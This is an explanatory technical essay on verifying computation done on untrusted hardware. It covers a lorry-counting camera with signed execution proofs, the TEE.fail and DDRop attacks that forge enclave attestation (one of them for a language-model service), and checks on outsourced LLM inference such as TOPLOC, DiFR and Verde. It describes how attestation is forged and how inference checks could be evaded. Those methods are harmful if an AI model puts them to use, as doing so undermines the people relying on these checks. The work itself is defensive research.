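*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) allows interruptions on the same type of chip. Whenever other software takes over, the secure world closes off the function's memory and starts a timer. If that software tries to access the memory, the secure world records the attempt and then allows it, in case it is urgent. Malware can make a run fail verification, but it can't forge a proof, because the signed report includes this record and the verifier can reject a run that shows interference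 or a suspicious delay.

### Why the sensor driver and the model form one function

The driver is the code that collects data from the sensor. Suppose it ran as one function and the model as another, each with its own proof of execution. The driver could correctly read an image of forty lorries and leave it in ordinary memory, where malware could replace it with an image of an empty street. The model would then correctly return a count of zero, and both proofs would be valid even though the count was false.

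VECODI avoids this by combining the driver, the inference library and the code that connects them into one function, F. F reads the sensor and immediately runs the model, so malware cannot swap the image in between. If F also crops the image and adjusts its brightness, it rules out the attack in which a few extra lines of code crop out the lane nearest the depot.

Malware could still act before F starts. Joia Neto and colleagues point out that changing the settings of a timer or an input pin can alter the values that a program reads. F should therefore configure the camera connection itself and not rely on settings left by other software. Kiri and colleagues make the model's provider responsible for this.

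The VECODI paper also lists as an advantage that F can reuse code from the normal world, which saves memory. This is risky for a verifier, because the hash covers F and its data but not code elsewhere on the device. If F called a shared routine to resize images, malware could alter that routine without changing the hash. F should therefore include everything that can affect the count.

Counting lorries also requires some memory of earlier images, because otherwise a lorry that appears in ten images is counted ten times. But VECODI erases F's temporary data after every run. Kiri and colleagues suggest extending VECODI so that F takes several sensor readings in one run and returns a list of results under a single signature. Another option is a design such as SLAPP, which carries protected data from one run to the next.

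### What the device signs

VECODI distinguishes three roles. The provider supplies the model and decides how often it may run, the consumer requests each run, and the verifier checks the result. In the lorry example, the camera's vendor could be the provider and the city could be both consumer and verifier.

After a successful run, the secure world signs a token with a key that belongs to this device alone. The token covers six items:

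| Item | Forgery that it blocks |
|---|---|
| The code of F | Running a different program, such as one that crops out a lane |
| The run's number | Presenting last August's result as today's |
| The model's identity | Using a model that ignores marked lorries |
| The public input | Secretly changing a setting, such as the score at which F counts a lorry |
| The output | Changing 120 lorries to 12 after the run |
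| The provider's public key | Using a function and model that someone else installed |

The device's key prevents the owner from running the same function on another device and presenting the result as this camera's. The owner also can't get a valid token by stopping F halfway, because the secure world signs only after F has finished. If the device restarts during a run, it produces no token.

The run's number serves as a nonce. The consumer signs a request containing the next number, and the device accepts the request only if that number is higher than the last one and within the provider's limit. If the city signs the requests, nobody can carry out run 501 before the city asks for it. The owner could still hold back an 8:00 request until 3:00 in the morning, when the street is quiet. A run takes less than two seconds, so the city could prevent this by rejecting answers that take longer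 than, say, ten seconds.

The numbers protect the city much less if the owner signs the requests. He could carry out runs 501 to 524 on a quiet Sunday and submit the results one by one on Monday. In Kiri and colleagues' design, the verifier gets the current number from a trusted source such as the provider, but the numbers show only the order of the runs, not when they took place.

The limit on runs is mainly meant to stop people from copying the model by querying it thousands of times. It also helps with a problem that zero-knowledge proofs don't solve, where a cheat tries many inputs in private and submits only the result he likes. A VECODI device won't run without a signed request, so a haulage firm couldn't use it to test a staged scene beforehand.

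To check a result, the city needs the device's public key, the token and the six items, but not the image. The camera takes the image while F is running, and it is never part of the signed message. The "public input" in the table refers only to harmless settings. As with Telraam, the drawback is that the city can't look at the image if it doubts the count.

### What the evaluation measured

In the main speed test, F took its image from flash storage instead of a camera, which gave a lower limit for the running time. Over 100 runs, VECODI took an average of 1,161.76 milliseconds. A comparison version that ran in the normal world, without the third environment, took 1,160.93 milliseconds, which is 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) less. Kiri and colleagues had wanted to run the comparison version entirely in the secure world, but the model didn't fit there.

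The 0.07% doesn't include signing the token, which took another 230.38 milliseconds. Kiri and colleagues leave it out because the comparison version would also have to sign its results. That is a fair way to measure the third environment's overhead, but an ordinary camera doesn't sign anything. It also doesn't check signed requests, which both versions in the test did. The paper gives no separate figure for that check, but an operation that does little except check one signature and update the permissions took 457 milliseconds. The check might therefore take up to a third of the 1.39 seconds needed for a run with a token.

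The device and the verifier could use faster cryptography by sharing a secret key, but anyone who can check a token with that key can also forge one. The city could then no longer prove to a sceptical haulage firm that the count came from the camera and not from the city.

Kiri and colleagues also tested the whole process with images sent from a camera over a serial connection. Ten runs averaged 1,428.42 milliseconds, against 1,427.57 for the comparison version. A lorry at 30 km/h travels about 12 metres in that time, so a camera with a narrow view of the street could miss some lorries between images.

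The VECODI paper also reports five attacks on the prototype: trying to read the private part of the model, overwrite the protected code, replay an old request, exceed the permitted number of runs and forge the link between a request and its model. The device blocked all five. These tests, one of each kind, show that the defences work as designed, but other attacks might still succeed.

VECODI's other main result is a reduction in the amount of code in the secure world. Its four main operations take 1,523 lines, 95.64% fewer than the 34,865 needed to run the whole function there. Kiri and colleagues present this as an improvement on earlier TEE designs, but the larger number comes from their own all-secure version, not a published system. The 1,523 lines also extend Trusted Firmware-M, an existing package of security software that users have to trust as well.

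The reduction makes it less likely that a bug exposes the device's keys. It does much less to make the count accurate, because the neural-network library still produces that number. VECODI moves the library out of the secure world, but the city relies on the library as much as before.

Even with the signatures, VECODI needs far less computation and memory than a cryptographic proof. *Bionetta* (2025), a proof system from Rarimo and Distributed Lab that requires public weights, can generate a proof for a run of a small image model on a phone in under 30 seconds. This takes up to 3 GB of memory, about 12,000 times as much as VECODI's board has. *FibRace* (2025), a large test of general zero-knowledge proofs on phones, found that phones with less than 3 GB consistently failed to finish one. VECODI's board runs the model in the usual way and then signs a short message, without proving each multiplication,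 but the verifier has to trust the chip. Xia and colleagues note that a zero-knowledge proof depends on cryptographic assumptions and not on a chip vendor.

### Where the guarantee begins

Kiri and colleagues say a verifier can confirm that inputs "were correctly captured from physical interfaces". Joia Neto and colleagues say more precisely that the guarantee of a proof of execution starts when a measurement is "first digitized" by the microcontroller. In VECODI's camera test, the camera turned the light into numbers before the microcontroller received them, so the guarantee begins at the microcontroller's input pin and doesn't cover the lens, the sensor or the wires.

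An owner could disconnect the camera and attach a small computer that sends images of an empty street. F would read the correct pin and run the approved model, and the secure world would sign a count of zero. A simple thermometer leaves less room for tampering, because the microcontroller can measure the voltage directly. But many thermometers use a part whose electrical resistance changes with temperature, and an owner could replace it with an ordinary resistor to make the device report a constant temperature.

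If the camera signed images inside its sensor, as Apple's does, F could detect the substitution by checking the signature before running the model. Judging by the 457 milliseconds above, the check could add almost half a second to each run on this board. The owner could still hold a screen in front of the lens or stage a scene in the street.

Kiri and colleagues exclude hardware modification from the attacks VECODI is meant to stop. They also exclude side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing or power use, and fault injection, which makes a chip misbehave by physically disturbing it. However, they assume that someone trying to steal the model can hold the device and copy its flash storage. These assumptions suit a company worried about malware and copied models, but not the lorry camera, whose owner has the tools and time to modify the hardware.

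The excluded attacks are practical. In *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) defeated TrustZone-M on several chips, including one from the same family as VECODI's, by briefly disturbing the power supply. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security on Cortex-M chips, describes further attacks that use fault injection or timing differences.

Some side channels don't require touching the device. In *M-Step*, Rodrigues, Bognar and colleagues (2026) used timer interrupts to pause secure software after each instruction, and recovered complete RSA keys from a program protected by TrustZone-M. VECODI uses a different kind of signature, so this result doesn't directly apply. But VECODI disables interrupts only while F runs and turns them back on before it signs the token. Keeping them off for another 230 milliseconds would make this kind of attack harder.

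VECODI also assumes that F is correct. If the driver has a bug, a malformed image could take control of F and make it return any count, and the secure world would sign it. The hash would still match, because the code in storage would be unchanged. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues leave it to the verifier to find such bugs, since the verifier has a more powerful computer and can test F before approving it. The city would therefore have to examine the driver and the inference library as well as measure how accurately the model counts lorries.

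## TEE.fail: attestation when the attacker holds the hardware

VECODI's threat model, the set of attacks it is designed to withstand, excludes hardware tampering. Intel and AMD make the same exclusion for the TEEs in their server processors, which companies use to run AI models and other sensitive programs on rented computers. In October 2025 a group from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a cheap attack on those processors that requires physical access to the machine.

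TEE.fail works on server chips, not on the chips in phones or window cameras. It is still relevant to the lorry count because the attacker holds the hardware, as the camera's owner does.

### Under $1,000 instead of $170,000

To carry out the attack in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues had to control the server's operating system and fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. Anyone who runs their own server can do both. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that the attack takes three minutes and that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase. After the attack, the attacker doesn't need to reconnect the equipment.

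Chuang and colleagues built such equipment for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000. Operators of services built on TEEs can therefore no longer argue, as they often had, that physical attacks need a laboratory and expensive hardware.

The underlying weakness is that when a program writes the same data to the same address twice, server chips encrypt it the same way both times. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values without breaking the encryption. Intel's earlier chips for PCs encrypted repeated data differently each time, but they protected at most a few hundred megabytes. A server may need to protect a terabyte, and at that size this method slows the machine considerably.

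The attack affected products from three companies in different ways. In the table, a virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others.

| Protection | What it isolates | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a program | Took an attestation key and could sign any report |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The same, because SGX and TDX share a source of trust |
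| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Took signing keys from software inside a protected machine |
| Nvidia Confidential Computing | Models and data on a GPU | Passed its attestation while running programs unprotected |

The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one because the keys stolen from AMD machines belonged to software that a customer might run, and an attacker could not use them to forge AMD's own attestation reports. An attacker could forge Intel's reports with the keys stolen from Intel machines, which had the status "UpToDate", the best a verifier can require. A customer who insisted on current software and checked every signature would therefore have accepted the forgeries.

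### AI models outside the protected mode

Nvidia offers Confidential Computing on its H100 and later data-centre GPUs. Before sending a private question to a language model, a customer can check attestation reports from both the server's processor and the GPU.

Chuang and colleagues passed both the processor and GPU checks on dstack, a tool from Phala Network for running programs inside TDX. They forged the processor's report with a stolen Intel key and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer. Goodin explains that the GPU report was accepted because Nvidia's reports are not tied to the virtual machine that uses the GPU. The programs they ran this way, including an interface to a language model, had no TEE protection, and the researchers didn't need to own a GPU with the protected mode.

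The Hacker News quotes the researchers as saying they could "even provide you with incorrect output, while still faking a successfully completed attestation process". A dishonest provider could therefore read the customer's question x, run a cheaper model in place of M, or make up the answer y. A zero-knowledge proof tied to the approved weights would expose a substituted model or a made-up answer, but the provider could still read the question.

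Nvidia replied that physical controls, together with trust controls such as those of Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. Pointing to physical controls is reasonable, but citing TDX is odd because the researchers got past the GPU check by breaking it. They attacked copies of the services, and The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail against a real one.

### What one stolen key is worth

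An attacker who opens one server and alters its results affects only that server's customers. A stolen attestation key is more valuable because the thief can copy it and sign reports on any computer, including one with no Intel chip. The reports can also describe servers that don't exist. If the thief spends $1,000 on equipment and invents a thousand servers, the equipment cost is a dollar per server.

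Services that admit anyone with a valid report are most at risk. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs inside SGX, shares one master key among all the computers that validate its transactions. Chuang and colleagues showed that an attacker who breaks into one of these computers can obtain the key, and with it the secrets of the whole network. Secret Network had already responded to WireTap, an earlier attack of the same kind, by suspending the admission of new members and accepting only computers on a list.

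A city could make the same mistake with its traffic cameras by accepting counts from any genuine camera of the approved model. A haulage firm that stole one key could then invent a hundred cameras on neighbouring streets and report heavy traffic on all of them, so that its own street looked quiet. If the city had registered each key to one window, the firm could use the stolen key to falsify only the count from that window.

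### Limiting the damage from a stolen key

Registration works only if every device has its own key. Each Intel chip does, and the key's certificate includes an identifier for the chip. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that even a forger with a stolen key can't change this identifier, so all his invented servers appear to be the same chip. A verifier can detect this if it records identifiers and finds the same one on many servers, but not if it checks only that the certificates lead back to Intel. The drawback is that the identifier also lets verifiers link reports from an honest owner's device, a privacy problem Apple avoided with its signed photographs.

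The city could also limit how many reports it accepts per key. A camera that sends an hourly count needs 24 signatures a day, so the city can reject any beyond that. Faking a hundred cameras would then take a hundred stolen keys. But if 50 cities use the same kind of camera and don't compare their records, a thief with one stolen key can send each city 24 reports a day, or 1,200 in total. A limit is also less useful for an AI server that legitimately needs to sign thousands of reports an hour, and it does nothing against a firm that only wants to falsify the counts from its own street.

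Once somebody discovers a theft, the maker can revoke the key's certificate. NVIDIA runs a service for checking whether a certificate has been revoked, but it would not have caught the borrowed GPU report, whose certificate was still valid. Discovering the theft is harder than revoking the certificate. Google finds stolen Android keys because people post them online, whereas a haulage firm with a stolen key would keep it secret.

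Even after a key theft is discovered, it may be unclear what the chip's owner should do. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's customer forum, Elod asks how to replace a stolen key and how soon verifiers will reject reports signed with it. He points out that a thief could take the key from a chip, sell the chip second-hand and use the key years later. The question had no replies in November 2025.

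Updating the chip's software normally gives it new keys, but this doesn't help if the thief has the secret from which the chip derives all its keys. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted this secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors without touching the hardware. An attacker who has the secret can forge reports for any software version, including versions released to fix earlier flaws. The safest course for a verifier is to stop accepting such a chip.

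### Evidence of where a machine stands

Physical attacks require access to the server, so a customer would like to know that it is in a guarded building, but attestation doesn't show whether it is. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that he can't tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signature. Many servers have a separate security chip, called a TPM, that records how the machine started. The cloud company certifies this chip, and the customer checks that the chip's report and the processor's report describe the same machine. The customer must then trust the cloud company not to attack its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the damage to the company's reputation would outweigh any gain from an attack, which is plausible for a large provider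 but less so for a small one.

In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs the servers signs a list of their identifiers, and the customer checks that the identifier in the attestation report is on it, so no extra chip is needed. This took about five milliseconds on Intel hardware, compared with 300 to 550 for a TPM signature. The organisation can remove a server from the list without waiting for the chip maker. AMD and Intel have similar schemes, but each works only with its own maker's chips, and AMD's is meant for cloud providers. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, instead keeps a shared register, and adding a server can require members to inspect it in person and vote.

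Apart from such inspections, none of this measures a location. TEE Anchor shows that an organisation says it manages a certain chip. If the organisation sells the server and forgets to revoke the certificate, the new owner can keep using it from a basement. A key stolen before the organisation bought the chip would also match the list, which is the danger Elod describes. Sakurai suggests resetting the chip's identity data before the chip goes into service. A dishonest technician still has access, and a government with a court order might too.

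Evidence about the machine would also help against a related attack that needs no interposer on the original server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a way to divert a customer's connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. With all seven methods they tested for tying an attestation report to a connection, the customer could still check one machine and send data to another. The flaw affected Meta's system for AI features in WhatsApp. Sakurai argues that checking who manages the machine would block the diversion if the compromised server is outside the trusted organisation.

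These schemes are worth having for a data centre, but with a camera in a private window they would only confirm that the device is in the home of someone the city has reason to distrust.

### The chip makers' answer

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and says the researchers had extended their earlier work to three generations of Xeon processors. Intel also told the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing chips with an update. A company spokesman said full protection would add significantly to the cost of running servers.

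Both companies had stated the exclusion before TEE.fail, but a customer could easily have missed it because other companies made broader promises. Goodin found that Nvidia had advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that the AI company Anthropic had described the enclave in one of its designs as including protection against physical attacks. Intel (2026) is now more explicit. In a table in its technical paper on memory protection, it rates confidentiality against physical attackers as "partial" and lists no protection against replaying old memory contents.

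Excluding physical attacks from the threat model affects which flaws get repaired. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which lets a dishonest cloud company forge AMD attestation reports using software alone. AMD acknowledged the flaw and listed firmware updates for three generations of processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. An attacker with an interposer can cause comparable harm, but vendors respond that such attacks are outside the threat model.

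In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) presented another interposer in *DDRop*. Its parts cost $159 when bought for ten devices, not counting development and assembly. The device discards selected changes to the server's memory, so the server continues with old data. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to make a virtual machine with a back door pass as an approved one, even in the stronger of Intel's two memory-protection modes. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD's chips and says that both companies again placed the attack outside their threat models. Sakurai, writing the same month, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

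Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat enclaves are supposed to guard against. The chip makers have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks when a bank rents servers in a guarded building and mainly fears intruders and faulty software. But Schneier is right about customers who use a TEE because they don't trust whoever runs the building. The objection is stronger still for a device at home, where the owner is the attacker being excluded.

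### A device in its owner's hands

De Meulemeester and colleagues say people with ordinary phones and laptops needn't worry about DDRop. The microcontroller that VECODI uses has its working memory inside the chip, so it has no memory slot for an interposer. Its owner would need a different attack, such as the power disturbances that defeated TrustZone-M on a related chip.

The danger of relying on attacks being expensive does carry over from servers to cameras. Suppose closing the street would add 3 km to each of a haulage firm's 40 daily lorry trips. At $1 a kilometre and 250 working days a year, the closure would cost the firm $30,000 annually. An attack costing $170,000 would take more than five years to pay for itself, and one costing $1,000 would take less than two weeks. A city assessing its camera's security should therefore consider what a false count is worth to whoever holds the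 camera, and expect attacks to become cheaper while the camera is in use.

Keeping the key inside a secure chip doesn't prevent falsified data either. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed in August that a compromised Android phone can have its secure chip sign false images without the key ever leaving the chip. An attacker who can use a key but not copy it needs a real device for each false identity, so inventing a hundred cameras would be expensive. He can still falsify the count from his own window, and because the registered key signs it, the city would have to find the error another way, such as by sending someone to count lorries for an hour.

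## INTELLECT-2 and Verde: checking inference done on strangers' computers

A company that rents a stranger's computer to run a language model has an easier problem than the city with its lorry camera, because it supplies the input itself. In the claim y = M(x), it knows x and has a copy of M, so it only has to check whether the stranger computed y from them. It could run M on x itself, but that would defeat the purpose of renting the computer. A TEE in the rented machine could attest to the computation, but TEE.fail showed how cheaply a server's owner can forge the attestation. Other methods make the second run take less computation than the first, or do a second run only occasionally.

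### A model trained with borrowed computers

In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion weights, with the help of computers belonging to volunteers it had no reason to trust. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The paper *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 285,000 mathematics and programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. In each round the volunteers' computers generated 4,096 solutions, 16 for each of 256 problems.

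Writing the solutions took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training. Prime Intellect therefore kept the training on its own machines and left the writing to contributors, whom it rewarded for valid work. A contributor could save effort by using a smaller model, choosing easy problems or stopping each solution early. A malicious contributor could try to damage the model being trained by submitting bad text.

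Prime Intellect used simple rules against some of these tricks. A formula based on the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions determined which problems each computer received, so a contributor couldn't pick the easy ones. A solution had to run to the maximum length or finish with an end marker that the model gave a probability above 10%. Reported rewards had to lie within set bounds, but that does little against a contributor who reports a 1 for a wrong solution. A trusted computer would have to mark the solution again to catch the false report, which takes little computation for a mathematics problem with a known answer.

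None of these rules shows which model wrote the text. For that, Prime Intellect used TOPLOC, a method it had developed earlier.

### How TOPLOC checks a text

A language model writes one token at a time, with a pass through the whole model for each one. Near the end of each pass, the model produces a list of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute the next token. In Llama 3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. They depend on the model's weights and all the text so far, so swapping the model or adding a hidden instruction changes them.

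Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, use the largest of these numbers as a fingerprint:

1. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's computer selects the 128 largest activations, ignoring plus and minus signs, and notes their positions in the list.
2. It encodes the positions and values compactly and sends them with the text.
3. The checker gives the finished text to its own copy of the model, which computes the activations for every token in a single pass.
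4. The checker selects its own 128 largest activations at the same points in the text and compares them with the contributor's.

The third step makes the check fast because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel, while the contributor's computer had to finish each token before starting the next. Jaghouar and colleagues say the check can be up to 100 times faster than writing the text. In *DiFR*, a later checking method, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say the parallel pass often handles only three to five times as many tokens per second.

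The encoding in the second step saves space by replacing the positions and values with a formula. Suppose the two largest activations are 3 at position 5 and 11 at position 9. The line y = 2x − 7 passes through both points, so the contributor sends only 2 and −7. A checker whose largest activations are also at positions 5 and 9 puts those positions into the formula and gets 3 and 11. If its largest were at 5 and 8, it would get 3 and 9, and the 9 would probably not match its own activation at position 8. With 128 points, TOPLOC uses a curve with 128 coefficients and does the arithmetic modulo a whole number. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full lists.

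A computer stores an activation much as scientists write large numbers, with an exponent that gives its rough size and a few leading digits. TOPLOC rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the leading digits differ too much on average. The tests by Ong and colleagues left a clear gap between honest and altered runs:

| What differed between the original run and the check | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
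|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Software for one part of the model | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC also detected a contributor who used 16-bit numbers instead of the promised 32-bit ones, as long as the checker also used 32-bit numbers. In these tests it accepted every honest text and rejected every altered one. The perfect record on honest texts is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after seeing how much honest runs differed. The record on hidden instructions is better evidence, because even the mildest of them produced nearly twice the permitted number of mismatches.

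Some cheats are harder to catch. Ong and colleagues could distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit numbers only by a small margin, and they expect slight changes to a prompt or to the weights to be hard to detect. TOPLOC also can't detect a contributor who writes the text with a small model and then runs the large one over it once to get the fingerprint. This is faster than writing with the large model, for the same reason that checking is.

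INTELLECT-2 added a test for this trick. A model mostly assigns high probabilities to the tokens it generates. If a small model generated the text, the large model assigns very low probabilities to a noticeable number of the tokens, so the checkers looked for a second cluster of probabilities near zero.

Making the fingerprints slowed the contributors' computers by about 1%. Prime Intellect's checkers examined a random part of what each contributor sent and usually finished within a minute. If a file failed, they rejected it, penalised the contributor and removed his computer from the pool.

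### Why honest computers disagree

TOPLOC needs generous limits because two computers can run the same model on the same text and get slightly different numbers, even when nobody has tampered with either one. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result.

Suppose two chips each keep three significant digits and add 100, 0.4 and 0.4 in different orders. The first chip works from left to right and gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. The second chip adds the two small numbers first and gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. The results differ even though neither chip has made a mistake. The 16-bit format used in most of TOPLOC's tests is about this coarse, with eight binary digits of precision.

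A neural network adds up thousands of products to get a single activation, and different chips group these additions differently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that the matrix-multiplication unit in Nvidia's A100 adds eight products at a time to a running total. Other generations group them differently. The software may also change the grouping when a server handles more requests at once, so an answer can depend on how busy the machine was.

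The same thing happens on ordinary processors. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), which deals with checking the numbers that represent texts in a search system, found differences of up to 0.00000019 between an x86 processor, the usual kind in servers, and an ARM processor, the usual kind in phones. With an 8-bit version of the model, the numbers changed by up to 0.03 depending on which other texts the computer processed at the same time, because that version's rounding scale depends on the whole group of texts.

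A difference in the seventh decimal place rarely changes a lorry count, but it can completely change a long text. If two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding may determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same request, sent 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights, produced 80 different texts even with the random element switched off. A checker who only compared texts would therefore accuse many honest providers.

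### DiFR: using the text as evidence

Language models normally choose tokens partly at random, which seems to make checking even harder. Karvonen and colleagues address this by having the provider and the checker use the same random numbers.

Suppose a model gives the word "street" a score of 5.0 and "road" a score of 4.8. A common method adds a random number to each score and picks the word with the highest total. If the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.6, the totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the model writes "road". A checker that uses the same random seed gets the same numbers and also gets "road". If the provider's text has "street" instead, the checker records a gap of 0.3. Rounding can change which word wins when the totals are very close, but large gaps or many small ones suggest that something else was different.

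The checker examines the text itself, so the provider doesn't have to send a fingerprint. More than 98% of tokens matched when both sides ran the model properly. When a provider secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits, the checker could distinguish the result from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A milder change, storing the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the checker could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness if it also had to allow for honest providers using several types of hardware.

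Karvonen and colleagues also ran that model correctly with different software, and its output differed from the reference about as much as it did with the 8-bit change. They left these runs out of their main results because they thought such a large difference shouldn't count as harmless noise. That choice is reasonable for a careful customer, but a provider using the other software could fail the check without having cheated.

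Fingerprints such as TOPLOC's show that a set of activations matches a text, but not that the model chose the text. A provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and send a valid fingerprint. DiFR addresses this weakness with shared random numbers, which leave the provider very little freedom in choosing the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also offer an improved fingerprint that detects 4-bit compression from two tokens and needs 25–75% less data than earlier ones. They recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

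If a provider won't share its random numbers, a customer can turn off random sampling and check whether each token was the model's most probable one. This is a good way to find honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could recognise such requests and use the proper model only for them.

### Reproducing the rounding errors

With any check that tolerates small differences, a cheat could hide messages in those differences or claim that rounding caused a deliberate change. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that checkers can usually avoid both problems by reproducing the rounding errors exactly.

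In his tests on Nvidia GPUs, repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit as long as the conditions stayed the same. The provider would have to record the type of GPU, the exact weights, how it divided the model among GPUs, the software versions, and how many requests it processed together at each step. Only the last of these changes while the model is running, and recording it takes one number per step.

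The exception was some software for models with compressed weights. It let parts of the chip add their results to a total in the order they finished, which depended on things like temperature and memory traffic. Another setting for the same model avoided the problem.

The checker doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs and the tables their circuits use for functions such as square roots. He compared 71 million intermediate values from one block of a 4-billion-weight model and found no differences. The program doesn't yet cover chips from other makers or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as most of the largest do.

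Emulating a GPU on an ordinary processor is slow, but a checker can do it for a small random sample of jobs. If a provider misreports a fraction p of its jobs, a sample of k jobs includes at least one misreported job with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, that is 96%. This probability hardly depends on the total number of jobs, so 3,200 checks would be enough for a million jobs or a billion. Cankaya estimates that checking a large provider this way would occupy tens to hundreds of processors.

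Exact matching also gives evidence of which hardware ran the model. If a provider claimed to use an A100 but ran the model on an H100, rounding errors would usually make the numbers slightly different, and the check would fail. However, nobody has built such an emulator for a phone or a traffic camera. On those devices, it may be simpler to run a whole-number version of the model with a fixed scale, as in the zero-knowledge proofs, because whole-number sums come out the same in any order.

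### Verde: finding the operation in dispute

All these checks require someone trustworthy with a computer that can run the whole model. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system from the company Gensyn, needs only a referee who can run a small part of it. The client gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, the referee finds out who is wrong.

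Suppose two providers run a model with 1,024 operations on the same input and get different answers. They must have performed some operation on the same numbers and reported different results. Bisection is the classic way to find that operation. The referee asks both providers for a hash of their intermediate results after operation 512. If the hashes match, the first disagreement comes later, and otherwise it comes at operation 512 or earlier. The referee repeats this on the remaining half, and after ten rounds only one operation is left.

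Verde narrows the search in fewer rounds by asking for many hashes at once, since hashes are small. For an inference, the dispute goes like this:

1. Both providers send a list of hashes, one for each operation in the model.
2. The referee finds the first hash on which the lists differ.
3. Both providers reveal their record of that operation, which contains the type of operation and the hashes of its inputs and outputs.
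4. If the records show different types of operation, the referee looks up the correct one in the model.
5. If they show different inputs, the referee checks which one matches the agreed weights or the output of an earlier operation.
6. If only the outputs differ, the referee performs the operation and sees who was right.

The last step takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. For a dispute about training, which may take thousands of steps, the referee first finds the step where the providers' results diverged. If the providers save 20 checkpoints at each stage of the search, they have to repeat less than 6% of the training.

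Rounding would often give two honest providers different results if they used different GPUs. Verde prevents this with Gensyn's library RepOps, which performs the additions that produce each number in the same order on every chip. It can still compute different numbers in parallel, because they don't depend on each other. With RepOps, inference with a Llama model of about 1 billion weights took 58% longer on an A100 and 218% longer on a smaller T4. With 8 billion weights, it took 98% longer on a larger A100. The published version works only with 32-bit numbers and a single GPU per provider.

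With 58% overhead each, two providers together use about 3.2 times the GPU time of one ordinary run. That is a lot of computation compared with an occasional spot check, but far less than a zero-knowledge proof requires. Xia and colleagues note as a drawback that outsiders can't verify the result on their own, as they can with a proof.

Verde guarantees that the client accepts the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If all the providers are dishonest and disagree, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that provider's wrong answer. If they all give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to resolve, and the client accepts it.

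### TAO: disputes with a margin for rounding

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) also narrows a dispute to one operation, but it lets providers use normal software and accepts small differences in results. A single provider runs the model and posts its answer with a deposit. Anyone who reruns the model and gets a substantially different result can challenge the provider's answer within a set time. If nobody does, the answer becomes final.

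It is difficult to decide how much difference to allow. The worst-case error in adding n numbers is roughly proportional to n, but it occurs only if every rounding goes in the same direction. Since some go up and some go down, the error is very likely to stay within a limit proportional to the square root of n. For 4,096 numbers, TAO's limit is about 16 times tighter than the worst case. Yao and colleagues also ran each model on several types of GPU, recorded how much the results of each operation differed, and multiplied the largest differences by three. For the language models they tested, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

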